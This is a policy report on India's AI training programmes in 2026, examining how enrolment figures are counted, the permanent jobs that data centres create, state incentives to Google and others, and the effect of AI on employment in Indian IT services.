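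To attract more learners, President Droupadi Murmu launched a "Skill the Nation Challenge", in which people complete a course and nominate others to do the same. The skills minister, Jayant Chaudhary, completed the "AI to be Aware" module and nominated another politician, according to NE Herald's *President Murmu unveils ‘Skill the Nation Challenge’ to make India AI-savvy*.

MSDE's online platform is the Skill India Digital Hub. Some people have taken YUVA AI for All through Skill India, so both ministries can include them in their totals.

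The ministry's more substantial AI training is part of PMKVY, whose short-term courses take 200 to 600 hours. Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026) reported the results for AI job roles in the fourth phase, up to 30 June 2026. Of 53,449 people who enrolled, 39,104 completed the training, 28,345 took the assessment and 25,466 earned certificates. The five largest roles accounted for 77 per cent of enrolments.

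| Job role | Enrolled | Share certified |
|---|---|---|
| AI data quality analyst | 15,469 | 31.9% |
| AI machine learning engineer | 8,986 | 62.0% |
| AI database administrator | 7,059 | – |
| AI DevOps engineer (releases software and keeps it running) | 4,962 | 71.9% |
| AI data scientist | 4,683 | 56.2% |
| All AI job roles | 53,449 | 47.6% |

The 39,104 people who completed AI training under PMKVY are only 7 per cent of those the scheme trained for "new-age and futuristic" roles. Their certification rate is lower than the 55 per cent for the whole fourth phase, mainly because so few data quality analysts have a certificate. Some analysts without one may still be waiting for an assessment.

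The job titles may also give learners false hopes. Many employers expect a machine learning engineer or data scientist to have a technical degree, and several hundred hours of training will rarely replace one. The same course could be very useful to someone who already programs.

Chaudhary told Parliament in August that the government had not assessed the demand for AI skills or the shortage of workers who have them. His ministry is expanding AI training anyway, although in 2022 it blamed PMKVY's low placement rates mainly on a lack of such information.

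### Training with technology companies

In August 2026, NSDC, PMKVY's main operator, announced a programme with Cultus Education and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The programme aims to train 160,000 people, according to webindia123's *NSDC, Cultus Education partner with AWS to train 1.6 lakh youth* (2026). Prokerala's *Empowering tier 2, tier 3 youth with future skills* (2026) reports that this figure combines two very different types of training.

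Of the 160,000 people to be trained, about 150,000 will learn the basics of AI and cloud computing from AWS's online material. The other 10,000 will take AWS re/Start, an intensive programme that trains people in groups for cloud computing jobs and connects them with local employers. The total counts both groups equally, though 15 people will receive an introduction for each one who trains for a job.

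The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting has a smaller programme with Google and YouTube, which offers 15,000 free scholarships to students and young professionals, mainly in media, animation and gaming. According to Asianet Newsable, participants first learn the basics of AI, and those who finish can go on to practical projects with Google's tools, partly in person. Kaur (2026), in *India Eyes AI Upskilling*, reported that the ministry's wider aim is to produce job-ready professionals. Fewer than 15,000 people will probably complete both stages.

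When Microsoft announced its investment in India in December 2025, it also pledged to give 20 million Indians AI skills by 2030. That is five million more than MeitY's entire five-year scheme aims to reach.

AWS re/Start and the Google scholarships are free for learners. The companies supply much of the content from material they already have, so each additional online learner costs them very little. Intensive training costs more because it requires instructors and contact with employers, which may be why AWS's programme offers so few places for it.

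The companies also have commercial reasons to help. A learner who practises on AWS or Google Cloud is more likely to recommend it to a future employer, and customers are more likely to choose a cloud service if they can hire people who know it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also need the goodwill of central and state governments for their data centres.

Learners can still benefit from courses that companies base on their own products. A company that updates its tools every few months can revise its courses much faster than a ministry, and many employers want experience with particular products. But a product-based course teaches less about when to choose a competitor's service, or when to use no service at all. The government could reduce this risk by requiring general modules alongside the company's own.

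### State schemes

On 5 August 2026 the central Indian state of Chhattisgarh approved a Rs 500 crore ($52 million), five-year AI mission. The state plans to train 600,000 students and 150,000 government employees, according to *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Approves Rs 500 Cr AI Mission, BEML Plant* (2026). The plan also includes 100 AI data labs, five centres of excellence, support for more than 300 start-ups and over 50 AI-based government services.

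If all the money went to training, the state would have about Rs 6,700 ($69) for each of the 750,000 people, twice as much as MeitY's scheme has in 2026–27. But the labs alone could cost about Rs 69 crore ($7 million) at the rate the IndiaAI Mission pays for a NIELIT lab. Some of the money will also go to start-ups and government services, so most people will probably receive a short course. The plan for 100 labs is ambitious, given that the IndiaAI Mission had launched only 31 nationwide.

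Gujarat has a shorter deadline. On 30 November it announced a plan to train 500,000 young people within a year in basic literacy, practical skills or advanced skills for industry. State and district committees will set targets and monitor progress, according to Prokerala's *Three-tier mechanism to oversee Gujarat's plan to train five lakh youth* (2026). The target is 5 per cent of Modi's ten million, close to Gujarat's share of India's population, so the state may be taking on its part of the national promise. The plan's results will depend on how many trainees go beyond the basic level.

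Uttar Pradesh has tested 50,000 students on its "AI for All" course. Their average score was 70.41, according to Hindustan Times' *Uttar Pradesh govt's ‘AI for All’ course* (2026). Test scores are better evidence of learning than attendance, but the state would also need to test students before they begin to measure what the course taught them.

### How many learners finish

Indian completion rates from 2026 are higher than might be expected for free online courses, at least for very short ones. Many people who sign up for a free online course never finish it, because signing up takes a minute and dropping out has no penalty.

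| Course or platform | Enrolled | Completed or certified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and technology courses on iGOT, early 2026 | 7.3 million | 5.38 million | 74% |
| YUVA AI for All, early 2026 | 130,000 | 80,000 | 62% |
| FutureSkills Prime, August 2026 | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | 57% |
| PMKVY's AI job roles, June 2026 | 53,449 | 25,466 | 48% |
| Two courses at the IndiaAI Mission's labs | 5,544 | 1,249 | 23% |

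The iGOT row counts courses, so one official can appear in it many times. The early YUVA figures seem to cover only people who took the course on iGOT.

More demanding courses generally have lower completion rates. A four-hour course fits into one afternoon, while PMKVY trainees must attend for weeks or months and then pass an assessment. Managers may also have pressured government employees to finish. The comparison is imperfect because a platform can count a course as completed when a learner reaches the last page, whereas a PMKVY certificate requires a pass.

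FutureSkills Prime has a completion rate of 57 per cent among people who enrolled in a course, but 38 per cent among everyone who signed up. Completion also varies by region. Kashmir Life reported that 57 per cent of learners in Jammu and Kashmir had completed a course, compared with 31 of 149, or 21 per cent, in Ladakh.

### What the headline numbers count

None of the headline numbers for these programmes counts people who found a job. Several count targets, and some overlap.

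| Programme | Headline number | What it counts | Where the same person may appear again |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY's skills scheme | 15 million | Target for learners by 2030 | FutureSkills Prime, which it funds |
| FutureSkills Prime | 3.4 million | People who signed up | YUVA AI for All |
| YUVA AI for All | 2.65 million | People who completed the course | FutureSkills Prime, Skill India, iGOT |
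| iGOT | 33 million | Courses completed | Within the same total, and in YUVA AI for All |
| SOAR | 159,000 | People enrolled | Any other basic course |
| PMKVY's AI job roles | 25,466 | People certified | Any basic course taken earlier |
| AWS and NSDC | 160,000 | Target for people trained | Both partners' own totals |
| Google and the broadcasting ministry | 15,000 | Scholarships on offer | Both partners' own totals |
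| Chhattisgarh | 750,000 | Target for people trained | National programmes |
| Gujarat | 500,000 | Target for young people trained | Modi's ten million |

Gujarat also plans to train about 450,000 government employees through iGOT. Each could appear in both the state's total and the central government's.

By August 2026 about 1.3 million people had completed a course on FutureSkills Prime, 2.65 million had completed YUVA AI for All, and 6.1 million officials had completed an AI course on iGOT. These figures add up to just over ten million, about the same as the prime minister's target for the following year. But an official who took YUVA AI for All on iGOT would be counted twice, so the number of people could be anywhere between 6.1 million and ten million. Some of those on FutureSkills Prime studied subjects other than AI.

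The government could settle the question by giving each learner a single ID across all its platforms and publishing how many different people reach each stage. It would also need to count short and long courses separately, or a four-hour certificate would count as much as a 600-hour one.

### Basic literacy and training for a job

PMKVY's short-term training takes at least 50 times as long as YUVA AI for All, but about 100 people have completed the YUVA course for every person with a PMKVY certificate in an AI job role. The total hours of study are similar. The YUVA course has provided about 11 million hours, and PMKVY's AI training has provided between 8 million and 23 million if everyone who completed it took a short-term course.

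Four hours is enough to learn what an AI chatbot can do, try some useful requests and find out that it can give false answers that sound confident, but too short to learn to program, analyse a dataset or run a cloud system. An employer who sees the certificate learns that the applicant is curious about AI, but very little about whether they can do a particular job.

Basic AI literacy is still worth teaching on a large scale, because most people who use AI at work will never build an AI system. In an afternoon, a shopkeeper can learn to draft a letter to a supplier with AI, and a clerk can learn to check its arithmetic. The course costs so little that it could be worthwhile even if only a small minority use what they learn. It may also protect people from fraud if it teaches them how easily AI can imitate a voice or a face.

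India's earlier digital literacy programme, PMGDISHA, trained 63.9 million rural people to use computers and the internet, Bose reported. With that experience, a target of ten million for a short AI course is realistic. The 63.9 million figure does not measure how many people went on to use what they had learned.

The government could measure the effect of YUVA training at modest cost by surveying a random sample of learners six months later and comparing them with similar people who had applied but not yet started. The survey could ask whether they use AI at work, whether they check its answers and whether their business has changed. A small practical test would be better, because people often overestimate their own skills.

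A short course can also lead people to longer training. Google's scholarships and Gujarat's three levels both start with the basics and then offer more advanced work. If one in a hundred people who completed YUVA AI for All went on to gain a job-level certificate, that would be about 26,500 people, slightly more than PMKVY had certified in AI roles by June 2026. That would require the government to fund enough places on the longer courses, in subjects for which employers are hiring.

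## Jobs in data centres and the training they require

A data centre needs many builders for a few years and then a small permanent staff. In Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the industry employs about 1.6 permanent workers for each megawatt of power it uses. At that rate, the growth analysts forecast for India up to March 2030 would create just under 10,000 permanent jobs, compared with roughly six million in India's technology industry. Most of the new jobs require electrical, mechanical or networking skills, which the government's AI courses do not teach.

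### What people do in a data centre

A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere. Operators measure its size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). The largest campuses can exceed one gigawatt, or 1,000 MW.

According to a December 2024 report by JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, a data centre building usually takes 12 to 18 months to construct, and a campus of several buildings can take five years or more. About 1,500 people work on a building at the busiest point. Some clear the land and put up steel frames and concrete walls. Electricians then install cables and backup generators, and pipefitters and air-conditioning technicians install the cooling systems.

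A typical finished building of 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres) has around 50 full-time workers. About half are employees of the operator or its tenants, such as facility managers, engineers and server technicians. The rest are contractors, including electricians, pipefitters and security guards. They have steady work because the power and cooling systems contain hundreds of parts that wear out, and companies usually replace the computers every five years.

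Few people who work in data centres write software. Customers run their programs over the internet, so a programmer who uses a server in Visakhapatnam can work in Bengaluru or Boston.

### Permanent jobs per megawatt

Staff at JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, estimated that the state's data centres had more than 8,000 full-time employees and contractors in the 2023 financial year. Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) put the number at about 7,600 for 2024, using federal employment statistics. Food & Water Watch campaigns for a halt to new data centres, but its estimate is close to JLARC's.

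Newer capacity seems to need fewer people. Virginia's main electricity company connected 1,910 MW of data centres in 2023 and 2024, while the state added 2,148 jobs in the whole data-processing sector, according to Food & Water Watch.

Industry estimates are often much higher. *Data Centers* (2026) cites a Brazilian study that two companies commissioned on a 100 MW AI data centre. In India, the developer Tillman Global Holdings plans a 300 MW centre in Visakhapatnam with 200 to 300 direct jobs and nearly 1,000 indirect ones, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Vizag lands Rs 150 billion data centre deal*.

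| Estimate | Permanent jobs | Capacity | Jobs per MW | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, JLARC | over 8,000 | 5,050 MW | 1.6 | Employees and full-time contractors |
| Virginia, Food & Water Watch | 7,600 | 5,050 MW | 1.5 | Permanent workers |
| Virginia, capacity added in 2023–24 | 2,148 | 1,910 MW | 1.1 | All new jobs in data processing |
| Tillman's project in Visakhapatnam | 200–300 | 300 MW | 0.7–1.0 | Direct jobs the project is meant to create |
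| Brazilian study | 1,860 | 100 MW | 18.6 | Direct and indirect jobs |

The Brazilian researchers used an input–output model, which traces spending from the data centre to its suppliers and estimates how many workers they need. Such models count gross jobs, including jobs filled by people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Methods that allow for this usually find smaller effects, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

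Dany Bahar and Greg Wright used a stronger method in research summarised in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Data centres tend to go to places that are already growing, so Bahar and Wright compared American labour markets where companies had built data centres with others where companies had announced projects and then cancelled them. They found roughly 100 to 200 additional jobs in a typical county over the first decade, and no change in wages. The study is still in progress, and they have revised some of their results once.

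### Job claims for Google's campus in Visakhapatnam

Officials have given very different job figures for Google's one-gigawatt campus in Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh. The largest, reported by TelecomTalk, comes from a state government release that cited modelling by Google and the consultancy Access Partnership. Pemmasani Chandrasekhar, a junior communications minister in the central government, gave lower figures when Google announced the project, according to LatestLY.

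*Lokesh Reveals the Master Plan Behind Google Jobs* (Kumar, 2026) reported in July that the state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, had referred to jobs in a nearby logistics park. *Vizag MP Bharat On Why Google’s AI Hub Will Create Fewer Jobs* (Kumar, 2026) quoted the lowest estimate, which the city's member of parliament gave in October.

| Who made the claim | Jobs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| City's member of parliament | a few hundred, perhaps 1,000 | Direct jobs |
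| Central government minister | 5,000–6,000 | Direct jobs |
| Central government minister | 20,000–30,000 | All jobs in the state |
| State IT minister | 5,000 | Logistics park |
| State government | 188,220 | Direct and indirect jobs a year, 2028 to 2032 |

The member of parliament's estimate fits the evidence from Virginia best. He belongs to the party that governs the state, so he had no obvious political reason to understate the number of jobs. Chandrasekhar's figure for direct jobs is plausible only if it includes construction workers.

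The state government's forecast of 188,220 jobs is two and a half times the number that JLARC estimates Virginia's entire data centre industry supports, even though Virginia has five times the capacity of Google's planned campus. JLARC's estimate is 74,000 jobs, including those supported by construction, suppliers and workers' spending. The Indian figure is higher partly because an Indian worker produces less on average, so the same spending supports more jobs. The state expects the project to add Rs 10,518 crore ($1.1 billion) a year to its economy, or about $5,800 per job, compared with about $123,000 in Virginia. The forecast covers construction, IT and supply chains, and does not show how many people will work on the campus itself.

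Other companies in the city have made more modest claims. In July 2025 the state approved a Rs 16,466 crore ($1.7 billion) data centre by Sify, an Indian operator, which was to employ 600 people. Projects Today (2025) reported that it was one of a group of proposals that together were worth Rs 20,216 crore and would create about 50,600 jobs. Sify's project accounted for 81 per cent of the investment and 1 per cent of the jobs.

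### An example of a one-gigawatt campus

If a company builds ten 100 MW data centres over five years and each takes 18 months, about three are under construction at any time.

| Group of workers | Assumption | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Builders, for five years | 1,500 on each of three sites | up to 4,500 |
| Permanent staff, low estimate | 0.7 per MW | 700 |
| Permanent staff, high estimate | 1.6 per MW | 1,600 |
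| Permanent staff, suppliers and jobs from their spending | 3 per MW, from JLARC's model | 3,000 |

The number of construction workers is the least certain figure. Chmura, an American economics consultancy, cites a study that put the peak at 0.7 to 2.0 workers per MW, which would mean at most 2,000 for the campus. JLARC's higher figure is more consistent with its statewide estimate of 28,000 construction workers while Virginia was adding just under 1,000 MW a year. *The Economic & Fiscal Impacts of Data Center Development* (2025), also American, estimates that a 300 MW project supports more than 4,800 jobs during construction. Indian builders use less machinery, so an Indian site could need more people than an American one.

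The 1,600 permanent jobs amount to fewer than three for every 10,000 people in India's technology industry. By a common estimate, Indian colleges produce about 1.5 million engineering graduates a year, or more than 900 for each of these jobs. After the initial hiring, the campus would recruit mainly to replace people who leave.

### Investment and construction in late 2026

India had about 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025. The ratings agency Crisil forecast in November 2026 that it would reach 7.5 gigawatts by March 2030, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). Customers have signed long-term contracts for nearly half of the new capacity, so developers will probably build much of it if they can obtain power and permits.

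The additional 6,000 MW would create about 9,600 permanent jobs at Virginia's rate. Indian operators may employ more guards and technicians because wages are lower, but even three times that rate would mean fewer than 29,000 jobs, or about one for every 200 people in the technology industry. Adding 1,500 MW a year would require about 44,000 construction workers at Virginia's ratio of builders to new capacity, but their jobs would last only as long as companies kept building at that pace.

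Two Indian forecasts are far higher. NLB Services, a staffing company, expects demand for nearly 100,000 skilled professionals by 2030, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre boom could create 1 lakh engineering jobs by 2030* (2026). *India Data Centre Pipeline to Create 4.33 Lakh Jobs* (2026), by the property company Square Yards, predicts 433,000 "ecosystem jobs", or 48 per MW, and uses that figure to forecast housing demand. Both companies would gain business from the growth they predict. NLB's figure could still be useful if it includes cloud engineers who work outside the data centres.

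The money promised by late 2026 was much larger than the amount spent.

| Measure | Amount | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Invested from 2020 to 2024 | $13–15 billion | July 2026 |
| Projects announced or under development | nearly $90 billion | July 2026 |
| Commitments by Google, Microsoft and Amazon | $80.5 billion | June 2026 |
| All commitments, according to NLB Services | over $126 billion | July 2026 |
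| Crisil's forecast for four years to March 2030 | over Rs 3 lakh crore ($31 billion) | November 2026 |

*Here's how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* (2026) gives the first two figures, and *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) gives the three companies' total. Crisil's forecast is less than a sixth of the $200 billion that ministers hope for. It is about $5 million per MW, so it probably covers buildings, power and cooling but not most of the chips and servers, which are the largest expense.

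In the year to September 2026, newly announced investment projects in IT services, mostly data centres, equalled 4.5 per cent of India's GDP, up from 0.8 per cent a year earlier, according to a note by the bank Nomura in Business Standard's *India's data centre boom lifts IT investments, but challenges persist* (2026). Nomura attributed the rise partly to the tax holiday, but warned that shortages of power and water could hold projects back. In November the Indian operator CtrlS announced a project of more than $1 billion in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, and Deccan Chronicle's *CtrlS to Invest Over $1 Billion in Major Bihar Data Centre Project* (2026) noted that the IT services company HCLTech was also investing in data centres.

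Construction lagged far behind the announcements. India added 387 MW in 2025, twice as much as the year before, but would have to add nearly four times the 2025 figure every year to meet Crisil's forecast. At Virginia's rate, the data centres that opened in 2025 would have created about 620 permanent jobs. Google had begun construction in Visakhapatnam by August 2026, according to *Google In Vizag* (Satya, 2026), but the site will not open until 2028. Some residents oppose it, and activists want a moratorium on new data centres across the state, according to *Power, water, jobs* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

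Planned data centres are getting larger. Developers had plans for 27 facilities above 100 MW by September 2026, up from 15 in 2025, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026). Larger sites probably need fewer people per megawatt, because one control room and one security team can serve more equipment.

### Who trains data centre technicians

India already teaches most of the trades that data centres need, though the courses usually don't cover data centres specifically. ITIs train electricians and air-conditioning technicians, and NIELIT teaches computer hardware and networking. Sector Skill Councils write the standards for short courses in fields such as electronics, telecom and construction. Data centre operators then have to teach new staff their own equipment and emergency procedures.

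| Work in a data centre | Closest existing training | What the AI courses offer |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply and generators | Electrician's course at an ITI | Nothing comparable |
| Cooling | Air-conditioning course at an ITI | Nothing comparable |
| Replacing servers and cables | Hardware courses at NIELIT | Little, beyond general computer skills |
| Running networks | Engineering diploma or degree, often with a company certificate | Some overlap in cloud and DevOps courses |
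| Security | Short course for guards | Nothing comparable |

None of the ministries appears to publish a count of the people it has trained for data centres. Such a count would understate the supply of workers, because many qualified electricians could do the work after some extra training. A count of electricians and cooling technicians who have worked at sites where the power must never fail would be more useful.

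YUVA AI for All and the courses at the IndiaAI Mission's labs teach skills useful in offices and AI companies, but a technician who has to repair a cooling system needs practice on real machinery. Many of the 543 ITIs and polytechnics approved for a lab presumably also train electricians, but none of the lab courses covers power or cooling.

The government could meet the need for permanent technicians fairly easily. If India creates 9,600 permanent jobs over four years, it needs about 2,400 new workers a year. That is fewer than five for each of the 543 institutes, and some of the jobs are for guards and managers. Construction needs many more electricians and pipefitters, who could also work on factories or power lines when data centre construction slows. JLARC reported that an electrical workers' union in northern Virginia expanded its apprenticeship courses from 300 people to 500 because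 of demand from data centres.

A shortage could still develop in specialised jobs. NLB Services warned of a widening skills gap in power systems, cloud operations and critical facility management. *India's Data Centre and AI Infrastructure* (Singh, 2026) lists talent among the resources under pressure. These jobs require years of experience, which a new course cannot provide by 2028.

Google's own training plans are for people who work outside data centres. On 1 December 2026, Google and Andhra Pradesh announced plans to train teachers in Gemini, Google's AI system, and to train staff at a public hospital in Visakhapatnam, according to NYOOOZ's *Google’s Andhra Pradesh plan adds an AI equipment facility and logistics campus* (2026). They also announced a facility that will assemble AI chips, cooling systems and network equipment into working units. This facility may need more technicians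 than the data centre, but the published summary does not include the number of jobs or training places.

### Hiring conditions in the tax holiday and state incentives

Neither Vaishnaw's remarks on the tax holiday for foreign cloud companies nor Outlook Business's description of it mentions a requirement to hire or train anyone. The value of the exemption depends on a company's taxable profit, so employing more Indians does not increase it.

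Andhra Pradesh has given Google's Indian subsidiary, Raiden Infotech, incentives worth Rs 22,002 crore ($2.3 billion) for an investment of Rs 87,520 crore ($9.1 billion). The incentives include a 25 per cent discount on land, a 10 per cent subsidy for machinery and several tax exemptions, according to Projects Today's *Andhra Pradesh grants Rs 22,002-cr incentive for Raiden Infotech Data Centre* (2025). The published summaries include no hiring or training conditions, though the full government order may contain some.

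If the campus employs 1,600 permanent workers, the incentives will cost about Rs 14 crore ($1.4 million) per job. This overstates the cost, because the project will also employ builders and bring in some tax. Telangana Today reported that the state will provide the incentives over time, and part of their value is tax that the state would not have collected if Google had gone elsewhere. Even so, employment alone cannot justify a package of this size.

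To avoid sales tax on equipment in Virginia, a data centre company must normally invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. In poorer areas the minimum is 10 jobs. These job minimums are low for such large investments, but the state can check whether companies meet them. Virginia still loses money on the exemption, recovering about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar it gives up, according to George Mason University (2026).

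India could require companies to pay for training instead of setting a minimum number of jobs, since a high minimum would push operators to employ people they do not need. Whether companies would accept a training requirement depends on how much the incentives influence where they build. Operators told JLARC that the tax exemption was a key consideration, but Brookings found that power, land and fibre-optic connections mattered more to the largest cloud companies, for whom state incentives were worth about 2 per cent of construction investment. Google's package in Andhra Pradesh is worth 25 per cent of its planned investment there, so the state was probably in a stronger position to ask for something in return.

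### Training budgets and private investment

Private companies will provide most of the investment, but most of the training in the government's plan depends on public budgets. The tax holiday reduces what foreign companies owe and sets aside no money for courses. Higher tax revenue from construction or Indian operators could eventually help pay for training, but only if the finance ministry allocated it to that.

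The central government's three main sources of training money come to about Rs 1,810 crore ($189 million) a year. This total combines MeitY's skills scheme for 2026–27, the yearly average for IndiaAI FutureSkills, and PMKVY's revised estimate for 2025–26, most of which pays for subjects other than AI. It equals less than 1 per cent of the yearly investment if the $200 billion arrives over eight years, and less than 0.2 per cent if it arrives within two.

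Servers cost far more than courses, so the two sums need not match. But a small contribution from investors could pay for a lot of training. For example, 0.1 per cent of $200 billion is $200 million, slightly more than the three budgets provide in a year.

In September 2026 the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, met data centre executives to discuss what was slowing construction. According to IANS, the official statement listed power, land, regulation and taxes, but not training.

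### Whether local computing creates jobs elsewhere

Vaishnaw's main argument for data centres is that they will create demand for Indian-made equipment and help Indian engineers build AI products. If he is right, most of the resulting jobs will be in factories and software companies rather than in the data centres themselves.

Some evidence supports the argument about factories. In Virginia, 68 per cent of data centre investment goes on computers and mechanical equipment, and most of that money leaves the state because the suppliers are elsewhere. A country that makes more of the equipment can keep more of the money. According to *AI Data Centres* (2026), Vaishnaw opened a plant in Pune in June where the American manufacturer Jabil makes data centre components, and said that electronics manufacturing already employed about 1.2 million people. But the most expensive parts are advanced AI chips,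 which India still imports.

There are also reasons to expect more work for software developers. Crisil found that data centre rents in India were 30 to 35 per cent lower than in comparable markets. Nearby servers shorten the delay in services such as live translation. Google says its campus will help expand AI services in India, including tools in Indian languages (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*). JLARC found that clusters of data centres can attract other technology companies and help build a skilled local workforce.

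However, lower rents may not make computing cheaper for Indian start-ups. The largest cloud companies took more than 80 per cent of the data centre space occupied in India in the first half of 2026. They decide how much of the saving to pass on, and rent is only part of their costs. Indian developers can already rent servers abroad, and distance matters little for training AI models. The tax holiday rewards companies for using Indian data centres to serve customers anywhere in the world.

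The American evidence cannot settle the question for India. Brookings found that employment in data processing rose by 56 per cent over a decade in places that received their first large data centre, but from a small base. Its study compared local labour markets, so it would miss a start-up in another city that grew because computing became cheaper. A better test for India would compare what start-ups pay for computing before and after the large campuses open, and check whether those that use Indian data centres hire more people. Google's campus will not provide such evidence until at least 2028.

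## Retraining IT workers as AI changes their jobs, 2025 to 2026

India's largest IT companies added more staff in 2026 than the year before, mainly by hiring new graduates. Meanwhile, experienced workers in testing, software maintenance and technical support were losing their jobs. Some public courses admit these workers, but the government has no intensive programme mainly for them. In November 2026 Nasscom, the industry's trade body, asked the government to fund one.

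### Why IT services are exposed to AI

Indian IT companies build, test and maintain software for clients, many of them American. They traditionally charge for their employees' time, and they employ many junior staff under fewer managers and specialists.

A company that charges by the hour earns less from a project if AI reduces the time it takes. If a project that used to take 1,000 hours now takes 800, the company needs 25 per cent more projects to keep the same people busy. It could charge a fixed price and keep the saving, but competitors with the same tools would soon charge less.

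NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, estimated the time savings in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025). It prepared the report with Nasscom and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which had observed more than 35 pilot projects with clients.

| Work | Productivity gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Simple applications, such as a dashboard | up to 50–60% |
| Writing code, testing and documentation | 15–25% |
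| Software development as a whole | 10–20% |
| Finding out what the client needs, and releasing the software | 0–10% |
| Running servers and networks | under 10% |

The pilots took place in 2025 or earlier, and AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the gains are probably larger now.

The roadmap also identified junior quality assurance engineers and first-line support agents as among the workers most at risk. AI can do the engineers' work of designing tests, running them and repeating them whenever the software changes. Support agents sort requests, set up accounts and fix simple connection problems, and NITI Aayog judged that AI could already replace them. Software developers and data architects are more likely to keep their jobs, but they need to learn to build AI models into the systems they design.

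### The fall in IT shares in February 2026

Shares in Indian IT companies fell sharply just before the government presented its training plans at the AI summit. The Nifty IT index of ten large companies lost 8.2 per cent in the week to 13 February, its steepest weekly drop since April 2025. A Reuters report in the Financial Express, *AI fears wipe out $50b from Indian IT stocks in Feb* (2026), traced the sell-off to a tool that the American AI company Anthropic launched in January. Analysts at J.P. Morgan noted fears that clients would move spending from IT services to AI. Vaishnaw gave his interview to the Associated Press four days later.

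Rajeswaran reported for Reuters that by 24 February the ten companies had lost $68.6 billion in market value and the index was down 21 per cent for the month. The index ended February down 19.5 per cent, its worst month since 2008, according to *AI shock hits IT stocks*. The loss by then was about Rs 5.7 lakh crore ($59 billion).

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so they are a poor guide to employment. A company that replaces staff with AI may become more profitable, at least until its clients demand lower prices. The largest companies were still very profitable in the quarter to September. TCS had an operating margin of 24 per cent and Infosys 21 per cent, partly because AI had made their staff more productive (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*).

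### Layoffs and hiring at the largest companies

TCS, India's largest IT company, decided in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people, roughly 3 per cent of its workforce and more than it had ever cut before. Largely as a result, India's five biggest IT companies together added only 3,097 employees between April and September 2025. They added 16,055 in the same months of 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

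| Company | Employees, 30 September 2026 | Change since June | New graduates hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +4,258 | 10,000 |
| Infosys | 332,542 | +4,480 | 8,000 |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | +6,450 | 7,192 |
| Tech Mahindra | – | +1,928 | – |
| Wipro | – | large fall | 1,000 |

The TCS figures come from *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), whose headline misprints the increase. The graduates listed for Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro joined between April and September, and those at TCS apparently joined between July and September.

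The table shows that four of the companies hired about 26,000 graduates, while the five together grew by 16,055 employees. The number of other employees must therefore have fallen by at least 10,000 in six months. The hiring figures are the companies' own. The consultancy UnearthInsight put the graduate intake for all five much lower, at 12,000 to 13,000.

HCLTech has a record number of employees. Its workforce grew by 3,158 between March and September, according to quarterly figures in IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). It hired 7,192 graduates in the same period, so the number of other staff fell by about 4,000. The whole decline came in the June quarter, and the number of other staff rose slightly in the September quarter.

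Many of those who left will have resigned to take other jobs. At Infosys, 12.7 per cent of IT services staff left voluntarily in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). If the rate was similar across the company, about 42,000 people resigned. Infosys finished the year with only 551 more employees than it started with. A company with that much turnover can cut thousands of jobs by not replacing people who leave, without announcing layoffs. It can also change its mix of skills by hiring, which weakens its incentive to retrain staff.

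Experienced workers in routine jobs seem to be worst affected. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard in October that companies were laying off more people than they were hiring as replacements. The gap was largest among workers with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support, and first- and second-line technical support. Her company sees many vacancies and job applications, but it has not published how many people have been affected.

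Most engineering students will never get one of these jobs. TCS expected to hire 25,000 graduates in 2026–27, Infosys 20,000 and Wipro at least 7,500. Together that is at least 52,500 places, or about 3.5 per cent of the 1.5 million engineers who graduate each year. Students can still choose different courses, which is harder for a 35-year-old tester who may have a mortgage and cannot easily stop working to study.

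### NITI Aayog's scenarios for 2031

NITI Aayog published its roadmap in October 2025, four months before Vaishnaw's interview. According to the roadmap, India had 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023, including those outside the technology industry, and another 2 to 2.5 million customer service workers. PIB's lower figure of 6 million seems to cover only the technology industry.

| | 2023 | 2031, if India does not adapt | 2031, if it does |
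|---|---|---|---|
| Technology workers | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service workers | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

In a foreword, NITI Aayog's Debjani Ghosh wrote that India could lose 1.5 million technology jobs or create up to 4 million. The 4 million appears to be the difference between the two scenarios, and the better one would add 2 to 2.5 million jobs compared with 2023.

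The forecast depends mainly on NITI Aayog's assumptions that IT services revenue would grow by 3 to 9 per cent a year and that the price charged for each full-time employee would rise by 5 to 8 per cent. Dividing revenue by this price gives the number of employees. The table below applies these rates for six years to a workforce of 7.75 million in 2025.

| Revenue growth a year | Growth in price per employee | Technology workers in 2031 |
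|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 5.8 million |
| 3% | 5% | 6.9 million |
| 6% | 6.5% | 7.5 million |
| 9% | 8% | 8.2 million |
| 9% | 5% | 9.7 million |

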